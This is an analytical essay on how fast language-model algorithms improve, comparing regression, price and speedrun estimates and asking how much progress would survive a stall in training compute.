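*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a larger set of models and examines whose algorithms improved. It compares the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's lasting advantage, and each model's peculiarities.

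Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year. The standard errors of the two coefficients used to calculate the 7.5× imply a range of about 2× to 25× for the total, if the errors are independent.

But an annual rate may wrongly suggest steady progress. In the regression, the estimated gain reaches 7.8× by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, with no further improvement after that. The total also depends heavily on which models are included. With only the 122 models from ten major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of 2.2×, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. With only the larger half of those models, they imply about 50×. As in the Llama comparison, a flatter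 slope for compute accounts for much of the difference.

These figures leave out methods that developers keep secret. If one company finds a better method and doesn't share it, the regression attributes the gain to that company's advantage or to a peculiarity of the model. Total progress at a leading developer could therefore be faster than shared progress.

### Prices and training contests

Two other estimates apply the same methods to different data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression to the price of running a model on a benchmark instead of the compute used to train it. It calculates that price by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Counting tokens matters because some recent models have a low price per token but use many tokens. For the models that offered the best performance for their price in 2024 and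 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and stronger competition. To exclude the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After they divided out the improvement in hardware, the remaining fall was about 3× a year. Tadepalli puts it at 3.22× for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

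The lowest estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million weights, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and everyone uses the same training data. The organisers publish every record and its code, so outsiders can see where the gains came from.

Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that efficiency at this scale improved about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6× a year. He found that contestants getting more speed from the same chips explained a factor of only 1.1 since 2024, and that nearly all the savings came from doing less arithmetic.

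Because the contest holds model size and data fixed, it measures algorithmic progress unusually cleanly, but only in a narrow setting. Some of the winning tricks may work only on small models or on this particular test, while improvements that matter mainly in large training runs can't show up at all.

Anson Ho, a co-author of two of these studies, surveyed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess for algorithmic progress across all of training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He warns that this guess could change from day to day for arbitrary reasons.

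| Estimate | Data | Method | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | statistical model, pre-training only | about 3× a year | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks, since 2023 | statistical model, most capable models | about 6× a year | 1–50× across model families |
| MIRI | models from 2023–2025 | cheapest model at each capability level | 16–60× a year | 2–200× (80%, around a forecast of 20×) |
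| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, October 2022 to March 2025 | regression, shared progress only | 7.5× in total, about 3.5× a year | about 2–25× in total, from standard errors |
| Gundlach and colleagues | prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | price of a fixed score, less hardware gains | about 3× a year, inference | 1.5–6.8× (90%, GPQA Diamond) |
| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun, applied to 2019–2026 | compute for a fixed accuracy, same data and model size | 1.6× a year | none given |
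| Anson Ho | published estimates | judgement, all of training | 10× a year | 2–50× (80%) |

### Catching up is easier than advancing

Matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind. A later developer knows the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on the earlier model's outputs. The first developer also had little reason to limit the computing power it used if the aim was to set a record. MIRI calls what it measures "catch-up progress" and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier.

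The gap appears even within a single dataset. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate 6× a year when they follow the most capable models and 9× a year when they follow the models with the best algorithms for their size.

In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, the least compute with which a major developer reached a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining, and Nvidia could not have made the small model with so little compute without first training the large one.

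If the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 60× a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need less than 2×10^24 a year later, which many more companies could afford. Developers with little compute could then stay close behind the leaders during a stall in compute growth. But fast catch-up wouldn't imply that the leaders could keep advancing.

### How much of the gain is better data?

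If efficiency had improved 10× a year between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, the newer model would need about a million times less compute for the same result. But the two models have broadly similar designs, and Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in architecture and training methods explain a gain that large. Better data is one likely explanation, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

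According to an argument that Ho credits mainly to the researcher Beren Millidge, developers used to train on raw web pages but now filter them heavily, choose the mix of data carefully and add large amounts of text written by other models. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. The estimates include the gains from this better data because they are based only on compute, date and score.

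Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce very large apparent gains. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, an apparent 33-fold improvement. But training both models took 103% of the compute used for the larger one alone. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but the larger model still requires a big training run. Training on text written by models raises the same accounting problem, because generating the text takes computation that published training figures usually leave out.

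It is not clear how much of the measured progress comes from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated progress of 6× a year when they excluded models known to be distilled, and 5× when they included them. The small difference is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't say which models they distilled, so the first sample probably contained some too.

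Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 on the HellaSwag benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered web text, compared with about 100 billion for the original, a gain of three to four times. For the smallest GPT-2, the gain was about tenfold. Gundlach thinks these comparisons overstate the benefit of the new data, because OpenAI probably went through a smaller dataset many times and did not choose the best balance of model size and data. He suspects that better text alone, with the amount of data held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. When he adds both better data and better use of it to the speedrun gains, his estimate rises from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year.

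If compute growth stalls, a gain from better data helps as much as an equal gain from better algorithms, provided that developers can obtain the data without extra compute. Careful filtering mostly meets this condition, but distillation from an ever larger teacher model does not, because larger teachers need more compute.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the tests. A model may then appear to need less compute for the same capability when it has only become better at one kind of question. HellaSwag, for example, asks models to complete short passages, and Karpathy's filtered text may simply have been closer to what it tests. Similarly, when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, perhaps because developers had concentrated on mathematics.

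The one direct check for whether developers tailor their models to benchmarks found only a small effect. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference could have been due to chance. Tailoring would make the estimates of progress too high only if it had increased each year, because a constant advantage wouldn't change the measured rate.

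### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, so the estimate of 3× a year for inference does not necessarily confirm the older estimate of 3× for pre-training. Training a small model for much longer than usual makes it perform like a larger one that costs more to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of 10. Some of the fall in prices may therefore reflect larger training budgets, which a stall in compute growth would rule out.

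Reasoning models, by contrast, need less training to reach a given score but more computation for every answer, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. On science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with roughly 10× the training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a reduction of about 40× a year. But it used so many more tokens that it was more expensive to run.

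A company with a fixed stock of chips has to use them for both training and inference. If its next model needs a tenth of the training compute but five times as much compute per answer, the company gains only if training was using a large enough share of its chips. None of the estimates in the table measures efficiency in terms of training and inference compute combined.

Inference prices also fell at very different rates for different levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a high score on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year and the price of a low score only 1.7×, so an average describes neither well. Tadepalli combines the inference estimate with three training estimates to get 2.5× a year. He gives the inference figure half the weight because he wants to estimate how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips could run, not how much better the next model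 will be.

### When some developers have better methods

Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the forecast of compute slowdowns, raises a more basic objection to the statistical estimates. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time, but some plainly had better ones. If developers with more compute also tend to be more skilled, for example because well-funded developers hire the best researchers, the analysis attributes to compute gains that came from skill.

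Suppose two developers release models in the same year. The richer one uses 100 times as much compute and scores 20 points higher. Suppose also that compute at the frontier grows 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and that top scores rise 12 points a year.

| Assumption about the richer developer | Value of 10× compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Efficiency gain per year |
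|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods equally good | 10 points | 7 points | 5 points | 3.2× |
| Better methods, worth 8 points | 6 points | 4.2 points | 7.8 points | 20× |
| Worse methods, worth 8 points | 14 points | 9.8 points | 2.2 points | 1.4× |

All three rows fit the same scores, so an analyst who assumes equal methods would report 3.2× in every case. The error can be large in either direction. Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study found. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

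Mertens and colleagues' results give the objection some support. All ten major developers in their main sample got more performance from their compute than small developers did, from an estimated 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to 60 times for Microsoft. Among the major developers, those with larger models seemed, if anything, less efficient, but this pattern was not statistically significant. Large companies therefore seem to have both more money and more skill than small ones, but among the leaders, the richer companies may not be the more skilled.

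The regression partly addresses the problem by giving each developer its own constant level of efficiency, but it can't account for a developer whose methods improve faster than others'. Models from the same developer also vary widely in efficiency. After accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. With that much variation, a few unusual models can easily look like a trend.

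### Which figure matters if compute stalls?

If training compute stopped growing, the relevant figure would be how much the best models improve each year at fixed compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues' main estimate is about 0.3 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 units for all progress at the frontier. This would mean that better algorithms and data account for 54% of recent progress. Compute growth of 5× a year should contribute another 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units, for a total of 0.57, close to the overall 0.55.

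Without compute growth, frontier progress would be less than a fifth as fast as before at the low end of the range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, and about nine-tenths as fast at the high end. These figures also assume that algorithms would have improved at the same rate without larger training runs.

Mertens and colleagues are more pessimistic. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and conclude that progress could slow significantly if compute growth does. In their comparison of Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, the extra compute alone would explain more than the whole gain.

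This probably overstates the role of compute. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4, using an outside estimate that they call very uncertain. Llama 2 was well behind the real frontier, since GPT-4 had already come out with about 25 times as much compute. Frontier compute in their data therefore grows 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, in under two years, whereas it grew only about 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4. When they excluded the models whose compute came from the uncertain source, compute remained the main driver of progress. But they left out reasoning models, and they report that including them makes frontier progress depend less on compute.

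Even the widely differing efficiency estimates disagree less about a stall than they seem to. Shares of growth depend on logarithms, so with compute growing 5× a year, the share of effective-compute growth that would survive a halt in compute varies much less than the efficiency gain itself:

| Efficiency gain per year | Share that would remain |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 23% |
| 2× | 30% |
| 3× | 41% |
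| 6× | 53% |
| 10× | 59% |
| 50× | 71% |

Ho's interval of 2× to 50× therefore gives a range of 30% to 71%. The 60× figure for catching up would give 72%, but it doesn't belong in this calculation because a model that matches last year's best with a sixtieth of the compute does not advance the frontier.

A better measurement would compare the best models of successive years at equal compute, at several scales, and include the computation used to prepare their data and generate their answers. Developers could do this with their own records, but outsiders can't, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI noted a recent year in which models improved with little growth in training compute, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment. It suggests that progress at fixed training compute is well above zero, though part of that year's progress came from reasoning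 models, which use more computation for each answer.

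## How much room is left for better algorithms?

Physical limits on learning are probably many orders of magnitude away, so algorithms should in principle be able to improve a great deal. It is less clear how much of that improvement researchers can achieve, because each further advance tends to take more research than the last. Some recent gains, such as those from correcting badly proportioned models, can happen only once. Gains from better training data and new ways of training may continue, but nobody can reliably predict the next large one.

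### The low-hanging-fruit claim as an equation

People who expect algorithmic progress to slow often argue that researchers have already made the easiest improvements. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, for example, argues that early machine-learning researchers usually weren't professional software engineers focused on efficiency, so their methods left a lot of waste for others to remove.

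A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, makes the claim precise:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is the research input, such as researchers' time or the number of experiments they run, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress changes when more research is done at once. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

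The exponent β describes how past progress affects further progress. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

If β is zero, a constant amount of research raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier. If β is positive, the same research gives a smaller percentage gain as A rises, which is the low-hanging-fruit claim.

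Suppose that β and λ are both 1 and that a field has just doubled its efficiency in a year. If the amount of research stays constant, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To keep doubling every year, the field needs twice as much research in the second year as in the first, and four times as much in the third. More generally, the field needs 2^(β/λ) times as much research after each doubling to keep up the pace.

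Economists call the inverse of that exponent, r = λ/β, the return to research. If r is 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. A higher r means returns diminish more slowly.

In the equation, progress has no upper limit. If β is above zero and research effort stays constant, progress keeps slowing but never stops. A field can therefore have steeply diminishing returns while it is still far from any physical limit.

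### How fast do returns diminish?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. The last column below follows from the paper's central estimates.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research, r | Research needed after each doubling to keep the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | about 15 months | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.3× |
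| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.6× |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.5× |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 1.2× |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.9× |

The ranges are 90% intervals. SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under fixed constraints.

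Only the chess estimate uses detailed data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change in thousands of games, so Erdil and colleagues could compare 255 measurements of its strength with the number of tests run each day. They estimated β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07), which is good evidence that improvements to Stockfish became harder to find.

For the other four fields, they had one figure for total progress and used the number of authors publishing on the subject as the research input. They also assumed that β was positive, so these results can't show whether returns diminish, only roughly how fast returns diminish if that assumption is right.

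A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can be badly wrong before then. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, which gives r = 2.4, about three times the careful estimate of 0.83. The simpler method overestimates r here because Stockfish was improving faster than it could sustain. If r is 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year supports only about 19% annual progress in the long run.

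The main estimate for AI uses this simpler method. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The result depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. With the same growth in research input, r would be 0.43 if efficiency improved 1.6× a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, and 2.1 if it improved 10× a year. Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year gives a range of 0.6 to 3.6, which doesn't include uncertainty about how fast research input has grown.

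Other forecasters have had to rely on similarly thin evidence. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a return, r, of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. If that means a tenfold range centred on the default value, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.

More years of the same data may not help much in estimating the exponents λ and β, because many combinations of the two fit equally well when research and efficiency both grow exponentially. Erdil and colleagues show this with data on US productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data gave only about as much information for telling the exponents apart as three independent observations would. The team couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

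The estimates for AI may also be too high. Epoch AI points out that some measured progress comes from using old methods in larger training runs. If researchers get the credit for gains that more compute produced, the return to research looks higher than it is.

Even an accurate measure of r, the return to research, wouldn't reveal a limit on progress. The figures for chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* imply an r of about 4.5, which is higher than the central estimate for any of the five kinds of software, yet growth in chip density slowed sharply after 2020.

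### Gains that can happen only once

The clearest example is the corrected ratio of training data to model size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that data should grow as fast as model size, with about 20 tokens for every weight.

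OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per weight. With the same 3×10^23 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gives a model of about 51 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, which would have performed better. Training on too few tokens per weight wasted a lot of compute only in large runs, which is partly why the mistake took two years to find. Developers can gain from correcting this ratio only once.

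Utilisation has a ceiling too, so a developer who achieves 40% of the hardware's peak speed can improve at most 2.5-fold. Poorly written code leaves more room at first. The 2026 forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that engineers could speed up a hasty first version perhaps 20-fold, and that another factor of 3 might remain even many months later. FlashAttention, which computes one of the main steps in a language model while accessing memory far less often, made some training runs three times as fast by itself. But engineers have to redo this work whenever the hardware changes, and much of it only prevents losses of efficiency.

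The post argues that some estimates of algorithmic progress double-count the engineering work that keeps chips running efficiently as their number grows. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, so utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers bring it back to 60%. They could fairly claim a 1.5× gain, but they have only restored the earlier utilisation, and the extra chips are already counted in the growth of compute. Double-counting may partly explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put progress at about 4× a year in 2025, a rate that would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. The post's author has never trained a language model and admits that it is odd to correct Amodei on this.

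Improving one part of a process also has a limit when another part stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary steps whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two steps each take 50 units of compute and researchers make the second a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Improving the second step further can save at most another 0.5 units, so any large gain has to come from the first. A field can therefore progress rapidly and then slow down, even though researchers keep improving the part they are good at.

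### Gains that may recur

New architectures, better data and new training signals have no such obvious limit. Each discovery happens only once, so "recurring" here means that researchers may make another of the same kind.

Changes to architecture have helped less in recent years. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced older networks around 2018 and was far more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all later changes to the core learning method together improved efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, contributed a factor of 2 or 3. Five other well-known changes together contributed a factor of less than 1.5, and the author adds another factor of 2 for improvements that nobody has measured carefully.

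*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes the improvement in image recognition and language models largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. If this is right, a period without a breakthrough is normal and no cause for concern. For language models, though, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides more direct evidence from experiments. It attributes most of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and little to small changes. Its experiments used very small models and cover methods only up to 2023, so they could have missed later improvements or ones that work only in large models.

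New training signals have recently brought larger gains. Rewarding early reasoning models for correct answers made training roughly ten times as efficient. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this improvement as being as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The gain is smaller on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI also lists an older estimate that individual improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting or tool use, usually bring gains of 5× to 30×.

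Reasoning models arrived in 2024, a year after a string of small gains in architecture might have suggested that the field was running out of ideas. But there have been only two changes that large in about seven years. A tenfold gain every seven years comes to 1.4× a year, and with 1.3× a year from smaller changes to the learning method, the total is about 1.8×. Any faster progress has to come from elsewhere, most likely from better data or larger runs.

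How much depends on data is visible in nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy released with its full training code. He trained it for $73, and it matches the largest GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a plausible way to divide up this 600-fold reduction:

| Source | Factor over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
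| Better learning methods | 5× | 1.3× |
| Faster code for the same calculation | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.3× |

The factors are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, but they show how much the rate of future cost reductions depends on whether gains from data recur. Excluding savings from cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or 1.9× a year. If faster code stopped contributing, the rate would fall to 1.7× a year. If data also stopped contributing, it would fall to 1.3×.

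Cunningham and colleagues expect one of the two main kinds of data improvement, filtering web text before pre-training, to be a one-time boost, because a developer who has removed the worst pages gains less from removing the next worst. The other, improving data for later stages of training, may have more room left. Developers have only begun to learn how to build good practice environments for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help design them.

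But these gains cost money. Surge AI, which sells training data written or checked by people, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. If developers have to spend several times as much on data each year to keep improving at the same rate, data is another research input with diminishing returns, and R in the equation has to include it.

Developers could also gain by applying known methods more consistently. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models. If that spread is symmetrical, the developer of a typical model would need only a sixth of the compute if it matched the efficiency of models at the 90th percentile. But the spread grows to 186-fold on hard mathematics problems, which suggests that many of the most efficient models are specialists and that a general model couldn't match all of them at once.

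### How progress went in older fields

Computer scientists have improved algorithms for sorting, searching and optimising since the 1940s, and in a few cases they have reached a proven limit. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than 19 million. Later programmers made sorting faster by using memory and processors better, but they could hardly reduce the number of comparisons this kind of sorting needs.

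For other problems, there is a wide gap between the best known algorithm and the proven minimum number of steps. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and theorists have since lowered the exponent to about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would mean about 300 times fewer steps than the ordinary method. The proven minimum is only about n², which would leave room for a 10,000-fold gain over the ordinary method. Chips that train AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but they still almost always use the ordinary method. The methods with the lowest exponents have so much overhead that they would save time only for matrices far larger than any computer can store.

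Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the computing power needed to train a language model. Such proofs are rare even for much simpler problems, so the lack of one is not evidence that current algorithms are far from the limit.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). A family is a set of methods that solve the same problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all since the first method, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. Progress in a typical family came in a few large steps with long gaps between them.

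In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for MIRI, Katja Grace looked at SAT solving, games such as chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. In most of these areas, the gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. Performance had usually risen in small steps, forming a fairly smooth curve over several years.

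The two studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson counted steps in theory, where a new method appears all at once. Grace mostly tracked the performance of working programs, which combine many methods and get frequent small improvements. She also chose fields with good records of progress. People tend to keep such records for problems that are still improving, so her six fields probably make algorithms in general look more promising than they are.

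The efficiency of working programs can also jump. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and the program's efficiency suddenly rose by more than the earlier trend suggested. The idea came from outside the chess programming tradition that had produced most of the earlier gains. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, but jumps this large were still uncommon in its simulations. Diminishing returns within one approach therefore don't rule out a better approach, but they also don't make one more likely to arrive in time to offset slower growth in computing power.

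Language models are more like the fields that kept improving than like sorting. Sorting is a single problem with an exact answer, while a language model has to do well on thousands of loosely defined tasks. Its developers can change the data, the training signal and the architecture, and it is unlikely that all three are near their best.

### The brain as evidence of room

The human brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, which adds up to 10^24 FLOP over 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). That is a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

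In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used the brain to estimate how much better AI software could get. They call the paper a rough research note. The estimate has three steps.

1. They supposed that the next models but one, which they called GPT-6, would train with 10^29 FLOP and be about as useful per operation as a brain. People learn with 10^24, so matching them would save 5 orders of magnitude.
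2. They judged that the brain itself is far from the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from better material. Evolution searched blindly, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on very little power. Davidson put the gain from removing these constraints at another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
3. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

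The first step depends on how much compute an AI system needs to match a person. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If training compute had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, then the largest run by that date would have used about 3×10^27 FLOP, well short of 10^29. Starting from 3×10^27 FLOP instead makes the gap to the brain 3.5 orders of magnitude and the total 7.5 to 15.5. The estimate for the brain's computation is just as uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so the result could be two orders of magnitude higher or lower.

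Most of the total comes from the second step, which is a judgement about learning systems that nobody has built. The reasons to think the brain could be improved are sensible, but they don't support any particular number.

Comparing a model's training with a person's lifetime is also a little unfair to the model. A newborn's brain has a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated that repeating that evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP. People also learn from sight, touch and practice, not just words. And some of a language model's extra compute goes into learning far more facts and languages than any person knows.

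These objections change the size of the gap but don't remove it. The brain learns a great deal from little text, which shows that an efficient method exists but not how to find it. Nothing suggests that the brain does this with the least possible computation.

### Room that research may not reach

If algorithms improved 3× a year, they would use up 13 orders of magnitude in 27 years. At 10× a year, that would take 13 years. Even the low end of the range, 9 orders of magnitude, would last 19 years at the slower rate. A physical limit is therefore unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in this decade.

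Diminishing returns could slow algorithmic progress much sooner. If r is 1, efficiency rises only in proportion to research, so a gain of 13 orders of magnitude needs about 10^13 times as much research. Suppose a field starts with 10,000 researchers and triples their number every year to keep efficiency tripling. After a little more than 12 years, it would need more researchers than there are people on Earth, and efficiency would have risen by about 6 orders of magnitude, less than half of the estimated room.

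Hiring would slow down long before that. If the research input grew only 20% a year and r stayed at 1, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 20% a year too, with most of the gap to the brain's efficiency still to close. With r at 2, efficiency would grow 44% a year. In both cases, progress depends far more on how fast developers can add researchers, data and computing power for experiments than on physical limits.

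## Would algorithms keep improving if compute stopped growing?

Algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. In studies of small models, which leave out gains from scaling up, training has become roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, compared with the common working figure of 3 times. The figures differ partly because some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so developers gained from them by scaling up. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a stall in compute growth could slow them down.

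### Improvements that grow with scale

A scale-invariant improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor for runs of every size. If it halves the compute for a run of 10^18 FLOP, it also halves the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A scale-dependent improvement might save half the compute in the small run and 99% in the large one. Its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one, depends on the size of the run.

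This makes progress easy to misread. Suppose developers adopt a new method whose efficiency gain over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training runs grow 5× a year, they grow tenfold every 17 months. An analyst who compares each new model with the old method will find that efficiency doubles every 17 months, even if nobody has discovered anything since. This apparent progress stops once training runs stop growing.

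*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others, mostly at MIT, tests how much past progress was of this kind. By an earlier estimate, training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the team tried to reproduce that gain from individual inventions.

### Small changes to small models

The team trained a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, then swapped one modern component at a time for an older one. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting the next token).

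| Newer component | What it affects | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block, not after | keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | how training adjusts the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | how the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | the non-linear step in each block | 1.17× |
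| Newer learning-rate schedules | how large the adjustments are over time | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. The team also built a "retro" Transformer with four of the newer choices reversed at once. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the full change from the older networks that Transformers replaced to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7×, but the team measured 7.9×. One explanation is that modern components suit one another, so removing one from a finished design hurts efficiency more than adding it originally helped.

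How much they overlap depends on the calculation. The team compared trend lines fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7× for the four changes, much closer to the prediction, and 5.9× for the whole step. The total stays under 10× either way. The team estimates from other studies that inventions it didn't test add less than another 10×. Together, these account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000.

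### Transformers against LSTMs

The older networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. The team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted the same formula to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and the exponent α describes how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It came out at 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. If the two exponents were equal, the Transformer would save the same factor of compute at every scale. With these values, setting the two losses equal gives

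compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

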